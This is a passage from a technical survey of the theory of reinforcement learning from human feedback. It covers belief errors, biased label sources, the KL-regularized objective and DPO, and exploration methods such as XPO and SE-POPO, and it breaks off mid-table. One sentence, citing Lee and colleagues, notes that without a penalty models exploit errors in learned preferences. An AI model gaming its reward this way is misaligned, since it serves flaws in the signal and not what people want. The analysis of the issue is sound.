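where $\Phi(o\mid s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s'$. The learner has to estimate $P$ and $\Phi$ from data, and each update with an inexact model adds a new error to the belief.

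Zolnouri and Cayci prove that these errors stay under control if the process forgets its past quickly enough. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and let $\kappa_\Phi$ be the smallest overlap between the observation distributions in any two states. Both lie between 0, for no overlap, and 1, for identical distributions. The condition is

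$$\lambda=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

The expected error of the belief after $t$ steps is then at most $(1-\lambda^t)/(1-\lambda)$ times a bound on the error from one update. This factor stays below 2 for $\lambda=0.5$ and below 10 for $\lambda=0.9$.

The condition is strict. With $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, any two states must share more than 60 per cent of their next-state probabilities. Clearer observations make it stricter, because applying Bayes' rule to a sharp observation can also magnify an existing error in the belief. If the hidden fact never changes during a conversation, as with the broken screen, $\kappa_P$ is zero and the condition cannot hold. The theorem therefore applies better to a mood that comes and goes than to a user's fixed circumstances. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so belief errors may remain small when it fails, but the theorem does not guarantee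 this.

When the learner fits a Bradley–Terry–Luce model to rewards based on these beliefs, the error in the estimated reward has three sources. The first is the limited number of comparisons, which more labels can remedy. The second is the inexact model of the environment. If that model is fixed, this error remains no matter how many people judge the trajectories. The third is bias from the regularization that keeps the estimate stable. The guarantee applies to a reward learned from given data, so it does not provide an exploration strategy or a regret bound.

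### Several imperfect sources of labels

Developers often combine labels from paid annotators, experts and other models, each with its own biases. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that an ideal labeller with a single reward function exists but that the learner hears only from $M$ imperfect ones. In episode $t$, each source compares the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. If the ideal labeller would prefer the learner's trajectory with probability $p_t^\star$ and source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_t^m$, the assumption is that

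$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|p_t^m-p_t^\star\big|\le\omega\quad\text{for every source } m.$$

The number $\omega$ limits the total deviation. Within this limit, a source may deviate in any episode and in a way that depends on the past.

Regret here is the gap between the highest achievable probability of beating the reference policy and the learner's own probability, as judged by the ideal labeller. Episodes played by the reference policy do not count towards regret. When outcomes are random, the policy most likely to beat the reference may not be the one with the highest expected return, as in the earlier example of the safe and risky policies.

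Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\max(\sqrt{T/M},\omega)$. Adding sources averages out random noise but cannot remove a bias they may all share. For 10,000 episodes and $\omega=10$, four sources give a bound of $50+10=60$, a hundred give $10+10=20$, and ten thousand give $1+10=11$.

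A learner that pools all the labels and allows only for random noise can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is of order $\omega\sqrt T$, or 1,000 in the example. Its confidence intervals are too narrow to contain the true preferences, so it can keep choosing a policy that looks good because of a few biased labels. Bias does the most harm where the learner has little other evidence, so the new algorithm gives less weight to labels on comparisons whose outcome it could not yet predict well. This limits how far a biased source can move the estimate.

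A budget of $\omega = 10$ over 10,000 episodes permits an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. A source that always favours longer replies by one percentage point requires $\omega = 0.01\,T$, so the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. The theorem therefore guarantees that average loss vanishes only if the sources' biases are temporary or become ever rarer, but persistent biases are common among annotators.

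The model also treats every disagreement as a mistake. In the kitchen example, 40 per cent of the judges prefer a clean floor to clean counters, and 60 per cent prefer the opposite. If the ideal labeller shared the first group's ranking, a judge from the second would contradict it in every such comparison, and the budget would grow by 1 each time. Nothing in the labels indicates which group is right, and perhaps neither is. A deviation budget suits judges who share a standard and sometimes misapply it, whereas a von Neumann winner doesn't require a shared standard.

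## 2023–2026: language models and the return to bandit-like settings

A labeller training a chatbot usually sees two complete replies to one prompt. The next prompt does not depend on what the chatbot wrote. Much of RLHF theory therefore returned to contextual bandits, with the prompt as the context $x$ and the whole reply as a single action $y$. The learner has no transitions to explore, and the same reply to the same prompt always has the same reward.

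The theory also adopted a feature of engineering practice. Training starts from a *reference model* $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually one already fine-tuned on examples, and a penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. Without such a penalty, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, models often exploit errors in the learned preferences, lose variety and invent facts. The usual objective is

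$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Some papers write $1/\eta$ for $\beta$.

### The closed-form optimum

For a fixed prompt, define the policy

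$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. If we substitute this into the objective, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ cancels and the value of any policy $\pi$ on this prompt becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

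The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi = \pi^\star_\beta$. So $\pi^\star_\beta$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^\star_\beta$.

Suppose the reference model responds to the laptop complaint by proposing a repair 70 per cent of the time, asking a question 20 per cent and linking to the manual 10 per cent, and that these replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy asks the question 60 per cent of the time and proposes a repair 29 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$, it asks the question 99.6 per cent of the time.

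The formula replaces planning, since a learner that has estimated the reward can write down its policy directly. It also makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, but two replies to the same prompt share it, so it cancels from their difference in reward:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y'\mid x)}.$$

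*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from 2023, inserts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and fits the policy itself to the labels.

Small errors in the reward also cause only a very small shortfall in the regularized objective. If the estimate is wrong by $\delta(x,y)$, the resulting policy is $\pi^\star_\beta$ reweighted by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and for small errors the shortfall is about $\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.5$, an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a shortfall of about 0.01, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 reduces the shortfall to about 0.0001. Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ labels, so the shortfall shrinks like $1/t$, and regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

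### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can reach this rate without optimism.

1. It receives a prompt and draws one reply from its current policy and one from the reference model.
2. It obtains a label and fits a reward function to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
3. It adopts the optimal policy for that estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty.

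If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is of order

$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension and $N$ is the number of candidate functions. A bound of the same form holds when no reward function explains the preferences. The algorithm then fits win probabilities, and the target is the equilibrium of a game with KL penalties, a regularized counterpart of the von Neumann winner. The best earlier result for that case implied regret of order $\sqrt T$. With a fixed dataset that covers the optimal policy, greedy learning needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ before.

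Greedy sampling works because the penalty limits how far the optimum can be from the reference model. The closed form implies that no candidate optimal policy makes a reply more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as $\pi_{\rm ref}$ does. Any reply that a candidate policy is likely to give will therefore eventually appear in the reference model's samples, but this can take many samples. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor $e^\eta$ is about 22,000, and, ignoring other factors, $e^\eta\log T$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$ only after about 340 billion rounds. Lee and colleagues give the factor in the same theorem as $e^{9\eta}$, which would be about $10^{39}$ at this $\beta$.

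The regret in this theorem also covers only the learner's own policy. Pacchiano and colleagues count the regret of both compared trajectories, and under their definition the reference model's replies would add a constant amount every round. The $\log T$ bound therefore suits a developer who pays labellers to judge poor replies, but not a service that shows both replies to its users.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) evaluates only the reply that the learned reward ranks highest. By this measure, the total expected regret of greedy learning stays bounded however long it runs, and learning from a fixed log requires on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons. The theorem assumes that, under every candidate reward function, the best reply beats all others by some fixed margin. This is a strong condition for text, because moving a comma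 produces a different reply of almost the same quality.

### Generalized bilinear preferences

The proof for greedy sampling uses the exact form of the KL optimum, so it left open whether fast rates depend on that particular penalty. Lee and colleagues answered this for preferences of the form

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\mu\big(\phi(x,y_1)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\phi$ gives $d$ known features of a reply, $\mu$ is a known link function, and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$. This model includes cycles. With two features and $\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$, place three replies at equal distances around the unit circle. Each then beats the next with probability $\sigma(0.87)\approx0.70$. The model includes ordinary rewards too, because features $(r,1)$ with the same matrix give $r_1-r_2$.

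The learner estimates $\Theta$ and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. Let $X$ be the amount by which the best opponent could exploit this policy, with the penalties included, and let $E$ be the estimation error. Against a copy of the learner's own policy, the first-order effects of the error cancel by symmetry, so an opponent has to play differently to gain from them. The penalty makes playing differently expensive. Up to constants, this leads to

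$$X\le E\sqrt{\eta X}+E^2,$$

and therefore to $X$ of order $\eta E^2$. The argument works for any *strongly convex* penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. KL divergence is one example and the chi-squared divergence is another.

The resulting regret bound is the smaller of

$$\frac{\eta\,d^4(\log T)^2}{C_{\min}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d^2\sqrt T\,\log T}{\sqrt{C_{\min}}},$$

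up to constants that depend on the link and the penalty. The exponential factor in $\eta$ has gone, but the learner now needs an exploration policy whose replies vary in every direction of feature space. $C_{\min}$ measures how well it does this and is at most $1/d$. With $d=10$, $C_{\min}=0.1$ and $\eta=10$, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one after about 4 billion rounds. The exploration policy chooses one of the two replies in every round, and its replies again do not count towards regret. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate such a policy by sampling from several models or at several levels of randomness.

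### Text generation as a deterministic MDP

Treating a reply as a sequence of tokens brings the MDP back in a simple form, with deterministic transitions. Let $Q^\star_h(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards, which is the expression in braces in the Bellman equation. With deterministic transitions, the expectation over next states disappears:

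$$Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)=r_h(s_h,a_h)+V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

Solving for the reward and adding up the steps gives

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)-V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\Big).$$

Since $V^\star_{H+1}=0$, the same terms can be grouped by state:

$$R(\tau)=V^\star_1(s_1)-\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(V^\star_h(s_h)-Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)\Big).$$

A trajectory's return is thus the best achievable return minus the loss from each action. Suppose a reply has two sentences. The first either asks about the warning light or guesses a repair, and the second is either clear or vague. If the first sentence asks, the return is 1 when the second is clear and 0.6 when it is vague. If the first sentence guesses, the returns are 0.5 and 0.2. The best achievable return is 1, so guessing loses 0.5 and a vague second sentence then loses another 0.3, which leaves 0.2. A learner can therefore fit a function $Q$ directly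 to judgements of whole replies, without first estimating a reward for each token. Chen, Jia and colleagues later used this identity for outcome labels in deterministic MDPs.

The KL penalty turns the identity into a statement about the policy. The regularized value is $V_\beta(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta}$, and the closed form from the bandit now applies at each token:

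$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}=Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s).$$

Let $\pi(\tau)$ be the product of the policy's action probabilities along $\tau$. Substituting $Q_\beta(s_h,a_h)=r_h+V_\beta(s_{h+1})$ and adding up the steps, all intermediate values cancel:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau)}=R(\tau)-V_\beta(s_1).$$

The optimal policy determines the reward of each trajectory up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels when comparing two replies to the same prompt, which justifies the DPO objective for sequences of tokens.

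### Exploratory Preference Optimization

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used the regularized identity to add exploration to DPO. It first proved that exploration can be necessary. *Online DPO* draws both replies from the current policy, obtains a label and refits. Even with only two possible replies, when $\beta$ is small there is a reference model for which online DPO can remain at least $\tfrac18$ below the optimum for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta=0.005$. The reference model almost never produces the better reply, so the learner can go all those rounds without seeing it win.

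This is compatible with the theorem on greedy sampling, whose regret bound also grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. Greedy learning is efficient when the penalty is strong enough to keep the optimal policy close to the reference model, but it may take exponentially long when the penalty is weak.

Between these extremes, fresh samples can help a great deal even without an exploration bonus. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with a new batch of replies from the current policy at each update. If each batch is large enough given the initial model's coverage of good replies, the error shrinks by a constant factor per batch, because every update also improves the next batch of data. A learner that samples only from the initial model is held back by that model's poor coverage throughout. With batches of fixed size,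 the error cannot keep shrinking at this rate indefinitely, since a finite number of noisy labels can determine the policy only to limited precision.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) handles the weak-penalty case as follows.

1. It draws a prompt, a reply $\tau_t$ from the current policy and a reply $\tilde\tau_t$ from the reference model.
2. It obtains a label, which makes one of them the preferred reply $\tau_t^+$ and the other $\tau_t^-$.
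3. Its next policy minimizes, over all rounds $i$ so far,

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i)-\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^+)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^-)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau_i^-)}\right).$$

4. After $T$ rounds it returns the best of its policies, which it can identify on validation data.

The second sum is the usual DPO objective, and the first is the exploration bonus. Its weight $\alpha$ is a tuning parameter here, not the slope constant. By the identity, the value of a prompt is $V_\beta(s_1)=R(\tilde\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde\tau)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\tilde\tau)}$. A policy that assigns lower probability to the reference model's replies therefore implies that better replies exist. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the bonus selects the one with the highest implied value, which is the principle of optimism.

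The guarantee depends on the *coverability* $C_{\rm cov}$. To define it, choose the single distribution over trajectories that best covers all candidate policies at once. $C_{\rm cov}$ is the largest factor by which any policy can exceed the probability that this distribution gives to a trajectory. In the example with two replies it is at most 2, however rarely the reference model produces the better one. According to Xie and colleagues, XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum of $J_\beta$ after about

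$$\frac{(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,C_{\rm cov}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, up to logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the range of returns, $\Pi$ is the policy class, and $V_{\max}/\beta$ bounds the logarithm of $\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\rm ref}(\tau)$. The class must contain $\pi^\star_\beta$, and the learner must solve step 3 exactly, although the objective is not convex in general. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can shrink as $T$ grows and the result then covers the unregularized return too.

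Treating a reply as many steps does not make coverage easier. Each state contains the whole text so far, so covering all states and actions is as hard as covering all complete replies. The MDP for text is therefore still close to a bandit with a very large number of actions.

### When the user or a tool responds at random

XPO's guarantee requires deterministic transitions, though the learner need not know them. A calculator that returns the same answer to the same input meets this requirement, but a human user or a search tool whose results change does not.

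With random transitions, $Q^\star_h$ contains the *expected* value of the next state, and the sum of differences becomes

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)-V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\Big)=R(\tau)-\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V^\star_{h+1}(s')\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big).$$

The last sum measures the trajectory's luck. In the original laptop example, a question leads to a state worth 0.9 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one worth 0.4. If the chatbot then makes no mistakes, the left-hand side is 0.8 in both cases. If the returns are also 0.9 and 0.4, a Bradley–Terry–Luce labeller prefers the conversation with the higher return with probability 0.62, whereas the deterministic identity predicts 0.5.

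More data will not remove this discrepancy. Luck averages to zero over next states, but a good description also changes the chatbot's later replies. DPO can fit the labels better by making the replies that followed the good description more likely, even though equally good choices followed the vague one. Xie and colleagues therefore consider the DPO objective unsuitable for random transitions without modification. The self-play methods for conversations do allow random users, but they target win rates and assume that the learner can compute these exactly.

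### The exponential factor and SE-POPO

The factor $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the XPO bound arises because the logistic link flattens at large reward differences. It matters in practice for questions with one correct answer. If labellers prefer the right answer to a wrong one 99.9 per cent of the time, the difference in reward is 6.9 and the factor is about $10^{12}$. Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and noted that all earlier guarantees had it.

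Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that exp(R_max) scaling can be avoided for single replies. They traced the scaling to the choice of opponent. XPO always compares its policy with the reference model, so its labels become less informative as the policy improves, as in the Preference-to-Reward reduction. A small experiment is consistent with this explanation. After two rounds of DPO, models trained with and without the initial model as the opponent beat that model almost equally often, but their average rewards differed. The model trained with it as the opponent won 86.8 per cent of comparisons and had an average reward of −4.09, while the other won 87.0 per cent and had an average reward of −3.35.

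Their algorithm, SE-POPO, improves the opponent in stages.

1. The first opponent $\pi_{\rm sam}$ is the reference model.
2. For $T$ rounds, a subroutine called POPO draws one reply from the current policy and one from $\pi_{\rm sam}$, obtains a label, and refits the policy. The objective is that of DPO plus a bonus for the policy's predicted win rate against $\pi_{\rm sam}$.
3. A uniform mixture of the policies from these rounds becomes the new opponent.
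4. The algorithm runs $K=\lceil R_{\max}\rceil$ such stages and outputs the last mixture.

POPO controls *preference regret*, the difference between the optimal policy's win rate against $\pi_{\rm sam}$ and the learner's. This regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ and does not involve the slope of the link. To convert it into reward, Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner's reply $y$ is at most 1 better than the opponent's reply $y'$, then

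$$r(x,y^\star)-r(x,y)\le20R_{\max}\Big(\Pr(y^\star\succ y'\mid x)-\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)\Big),$$

where $y^\star$ is the best reply. Against a good opponent, a small shortfall in win rate thus means a small shortfall in reward.

When an early opponent is poor, a rough result is enough to improve on it. Suppose the opponent's reply is worth 0 and the best reply is worth 10, so the best reply wins almost every comparison. If POPO finds a reply whose win rate is within 0.1 of the best reply's, that reply wins at least 90 per cent of the time and must be worth at least 2.2. It then becomes the next opponent.

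The total number of samples is

$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is a reward class that contains the true function. At $R_{\max}=6.9$, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 740,000, compared with $10^{12}$ for the exponential factor. The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. If rewards are linear instead, the logistic curve bends that structure, and the standard eluder dimension of the win probabilities can itself grow with $1/\alpha$. Chen, Chen and colleagues extend the result to general classes through another complexity measure, so whether the bound is truly polynomial in the range depends on how that measure behaves for the class in question.

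In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, SE-POPO scored 40.1 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, XPO 38.2 and iterated DPO 36.1. On new prompts from the training distribution, their win rates were 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4 per cent respectively. These differences are small, and the two exploratory methods, SE-POPO and XPO, produced somewhat longer replies than iterated DPO.

A follow-up paper, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adds a bonus for pairs of replies whose features differ in ways that past comparisons have rarely covered. The method is still a contextual bandit method, and the paper bounds its preference regret. The width of its confidence intervals includes the inverse of the smallest slope, so the exponential factor reappears there.

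### Random transitions in the theory of 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues left token-level MDPs and multi-turn conversations to future work. Random transitions undermine both parts of their argument. Even two runs of the best policy can have very different returns, so a better opponent no longer keeps the compared returns close together. Low preference regret also no longer implies a high return. With a logistic link of scale 3, the risky policy from the earlier example has a higher expected return than the safe one but wins only 43 per cent of their comparisons, so POPO with the safe policy as its opponent should keep the safe policy.

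The 2026 theorems that allow random transitions either keep a constant that can be exponentially large or give guarantees for something other than return. Pavlovic and colleagues fit the reward by logistic regression on differences between trajectories, add random noise to the estimate to encourage exploration, and compute two policies from independent draws. In a moderately smooth environment, their regret grows like $T^{5/6}$. The bound also contains the factor $\kappa$ for return differences of up to $H$, and this factor grows exponentially with the number of steps. Shi and colleagues avoid converting preferences into returns by stating their guarantees as probabilities of beating the reference policy, on the ground that the labels provide direct information about these probabilities.

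For learning from a fixed dataset, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds the part of the error in expected return that comes from a misestimated reward by

$$\sqrt{\frac{H\,C_{sa}(\pi)}{2\alpha_C}\,\Delta L}.$$

$C_{sa}(\pi)$ describes how well the data cover the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits, and $\Delta L$ is the excess loss in predicting the labels. The bound depends on coverage of single steps instead of whole trajectories, which can make it much tighter when many trajectories pass through the same states. The constant $\alpha_C$ measures how strongly prediction loss responds to errors in return. For the logistic link, it can be as small as the link's slope between the compared returns, and a learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose comparisons with closer returns.

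## 2025: exploring with one label per trajectory

A learner that explores can choose its own trajectories, but with one label per episode it still has to work out which actions led to the result. The regret bounds of 2020–2022 apply to returns that are linear in known features, and later bounds for general function classes require the return to have a small eluder dimension. Chen, Jia and colleagues instead put a condition on the environment, and prove that a polynomial number of episodes is enough if a single distribution can cover all the states and actions that the candidate policies reach. They also prove that when this condition fails, learning from outcome labels can take exponentially more episodes than learning from process rewards.

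### Covering states instead of trajectories

The condition comes from Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, who studied learners that see every reward. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The *coverability* of an environment is

$$C_{\rm cov}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\max_{h,\pi,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

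For a fixed dataset, $\mu$ is given, and the largest ratio is the dataset's *concentrability*. Coverability is therefore the best concentrability that any dataset could have. An exploring learner does not need such a dataset or knowledge of the best $\mu$, because the proof only requires that such a $\mu$ exists.

The best $\mu_h$ gives each pair a probability proportional to the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. This leads to a simpler formula,

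$$C_{\rm cov}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

Suppose a laptop conversation has two turns, and in each turn the chatbot can guess a repair or ask a question. A guess in the first turn always leads to another complaint. A question leads to a useful description with probability 0.8 and to a vague one otherwise.

| State at the second turn | Highest probability of reaching it | Contribution from two replies |
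|---|---|---|
| Another complaint | 1 | 2 |
| Useful description | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Vague description | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 4, and the first turn gives only 2, so $C_{\rm cov}=4$. The vague description adds little because no policy can reach it often.

Coverability is never more than $SA$ and can be far smaller. If users can phrase each of the three messages in a million ways, the environment has three million states at the second turn. But as long as the wording has no effect on what happens next, $C_{\rm cov}$ is still 4. Xie, Foster and colleagues describe such environments as *block MDPs*, in which a few hidden situations produce many observations.

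Exploratory Preference Optimization also has a guarantee based on coverability, but the distribution has to cover complete trajectories. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the coefficient is at most 10 for covering states and actions, compared with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for covering trajectories if every deterministic policy is a candidate. With 50 steps, the first coefficient is still at most 10, but the second is about $10^{15}$. Covering states and actions loses this advantage if each state contains the whole dialogue so far.

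### The algorithm

The learner in Chen and colleagues' paper starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions and a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions. Each value function $f_h(s,a)$ estimates $Q^\star_h(s,a)$. The learner also fixes a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, which can be as simple as always taking the same action. Each round has three steps.

1. From all the data so far, the learner chooses $f$ and $R$ together to maximize

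$$\lambda\,\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-L_{\rm Bellman}(f,R)-L_{\rm label}(R).$$

2. It takes the policy $\pi_t$ that always chooses the action with the highest value under $f$.
3. For each $h$ from 1 to $H$, it runs one episode in which it follows $\pi_t$ for the first $h$ steps and $\pi_{\rm ref}$ for the rest. It records the trajectory and its outcome label.

After $T$ rounds, the output is one of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$, chosen at random.

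The first term of the objective is the predicted return, and $\lambda$ controls how optimistic the learner is. The label loss is the squared error in predicting outcomes,

$$L_{\rm label}(R)=\sum_{(\tau,r)}\big(R(\tau)-r\big)^2.$$

The Bellman loss measures how far $f$ and $R$ are from satisfying the Bellman equation. For every recorded step, the learner squares the difference between $f_h(s_h,a_h)$ and a target, which is the step's reward under $R$ plus the highest value that $f$ assigns to any action in the next state. It adds up these squares and subtracts the smallest total that any function in a third class, $\mathcal G$, achieves for the same targets.

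The subtraction removes the part of the loss caused by random transitions. In the original laptop example, a question is worth 0.8 because it leads to a state worth 0.9 with probability 0.8 and to one worth 0.4 otherwise. Even the correct value of 0.8 therefore has an average squared error of $0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times0.4^2=0.04$. No function of the current state and action can have a lower error, so after the subtraction the correct value function has a loss of about zero.

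### How switching policies isolates credit

Suppose the chatbot tests a new policy in conversations of three turns. The average label is 0.5 if it switches to the reference policy after the first turn, 0.7 if it switches after the second, and 0.6 if it never switches. In the first two cases, the new policy chooses the first reply and the reference policy chooses the third. Only the policy choosing the second reply differs, so the new policy's second reply is worth 0.2 more than the reference policy's. By the same reasoning, its third reply is worth 0.1 less. Neither difference can be calculated from the 0.6 average alone.

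The algorithm never computes these differences. It fits one reward function to episodes with every switching time, and the proof shows that this has the same effect. Let $D_h(s,a)$ be the error in the fitted reward at step $h$, and let $D(\tau)$ be the total error along a trajectory. Let $\bar D_h(s)$ be the expected error over the rest of the episode if the learner follows $\pi_{\rm ref}$ from state $s$, with $\bar D_1$ and $\bar D_{H+1}$ set to zero. Then

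$$D(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(D_h(s_h,a_h)+\bar D_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\bar D_h(s_h)\Big),$$

because the added terms cancel. After the first step, each term of the sum is the expected total error when the learner switches after step $h$, minus the expected total error when it switches after step $h-1$. If the fitted reward predicts the labels well for all switching times, every term must be small. In symbols, with $\pi\circ_h\pi_{\rm ref}$ for the policy that switches after step $h$,

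$$\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\Big(D_h+\bar D_{h+1}-\bar D_h\Big)^2\le4\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi\circ_h\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[D(\tau)^2\big].$$

The individual errors $D_h$ can still be large. The added terms are a case of potential shaping, so they do not change which policy is best. The learner therefore solves enough of the credit assignment problem to find that policy.

Each term in the sum depends on only one state, one action and the next state. An error that was small under all earlier policies can be large under a new one only if the new policy often visits pairs that the earlier ones rarely visited. Coverability limits how many times this can happen. Without the switches, the learner would have evidence only about total errors, and the same argument would require coverage of whole trajectories. Chen and colleagues adapted this step from an analysis of fixed datasets by Jia, Rakhlin and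 Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*

Because of the switches, all but one of the $H$ episodes in each round end under the reference policy, which may be poor. The theorem therefore bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good policy, but not the regret during the search.

### The bound and its assumptions

With high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after

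$$\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{C_{\rm cov}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes. The total return is at most 1, and $d$ is the logarithm of the size of the function classes, which is roughly the number of parameters per step. The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The return is a sum of rewards that depend on the current state and action.
- $\mathcal F$ contains the optimal value function and $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function (realizability).
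- For every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ and every $R$ in $\mathcal R$, the class $\mathcal G$ contains the result of one Bellman update of $f$ with reward $R$ (completeness).
- Every episode starts in the same state.

Completeness is more demanding here than with process rewards, where it has to hold only for the true reward function. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ or $\mathcal R$ makes realizability more plausible but can break completeness, because $\mathcal G$ must then contain more updates. Small violations of these two conditions are tolerable, but in the detailed version of the theorem, an approximation error in the function classes can add up to about $\sqrt{C_{\rm cov}}\,H^2$ times its size to the final error. For $C_{\rm cov}=50$ and $H=10$, this factor is about 700.

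In the running example of 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, both $C_{\rm cov}$ and $d$ are at most 50. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 250 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Xie, Foster and colleagues analysed the GOLF algorithm with process rewards, and their regret bound corresponds to $C_{\rm cov}\,d\,H^2/\varepsilon^2$, or 25 million episodes. By these bounds, seeing only the outcome multiplies the number of episodes by $H$. UCBVI-TS, the earlier method for total rewards in tabular MDPs, reached the same relative accuracy after 1.25 billion episodes. But UCBVI-TS runs quickly, whereas nobody knows how to do the maximization over $f$ and $R$ efficiently for general function classes.

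### Why the reward cannot come first

A simpler method would fit a reward function to the labels and then give its per-step rewards to an existing exploration algorithm. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which this method never finds the best policy. The example has two steps, each with one state and two actions, A and B. The first action makes no difference, and the learner considers two reward functions.

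| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B | Return with A | Return with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
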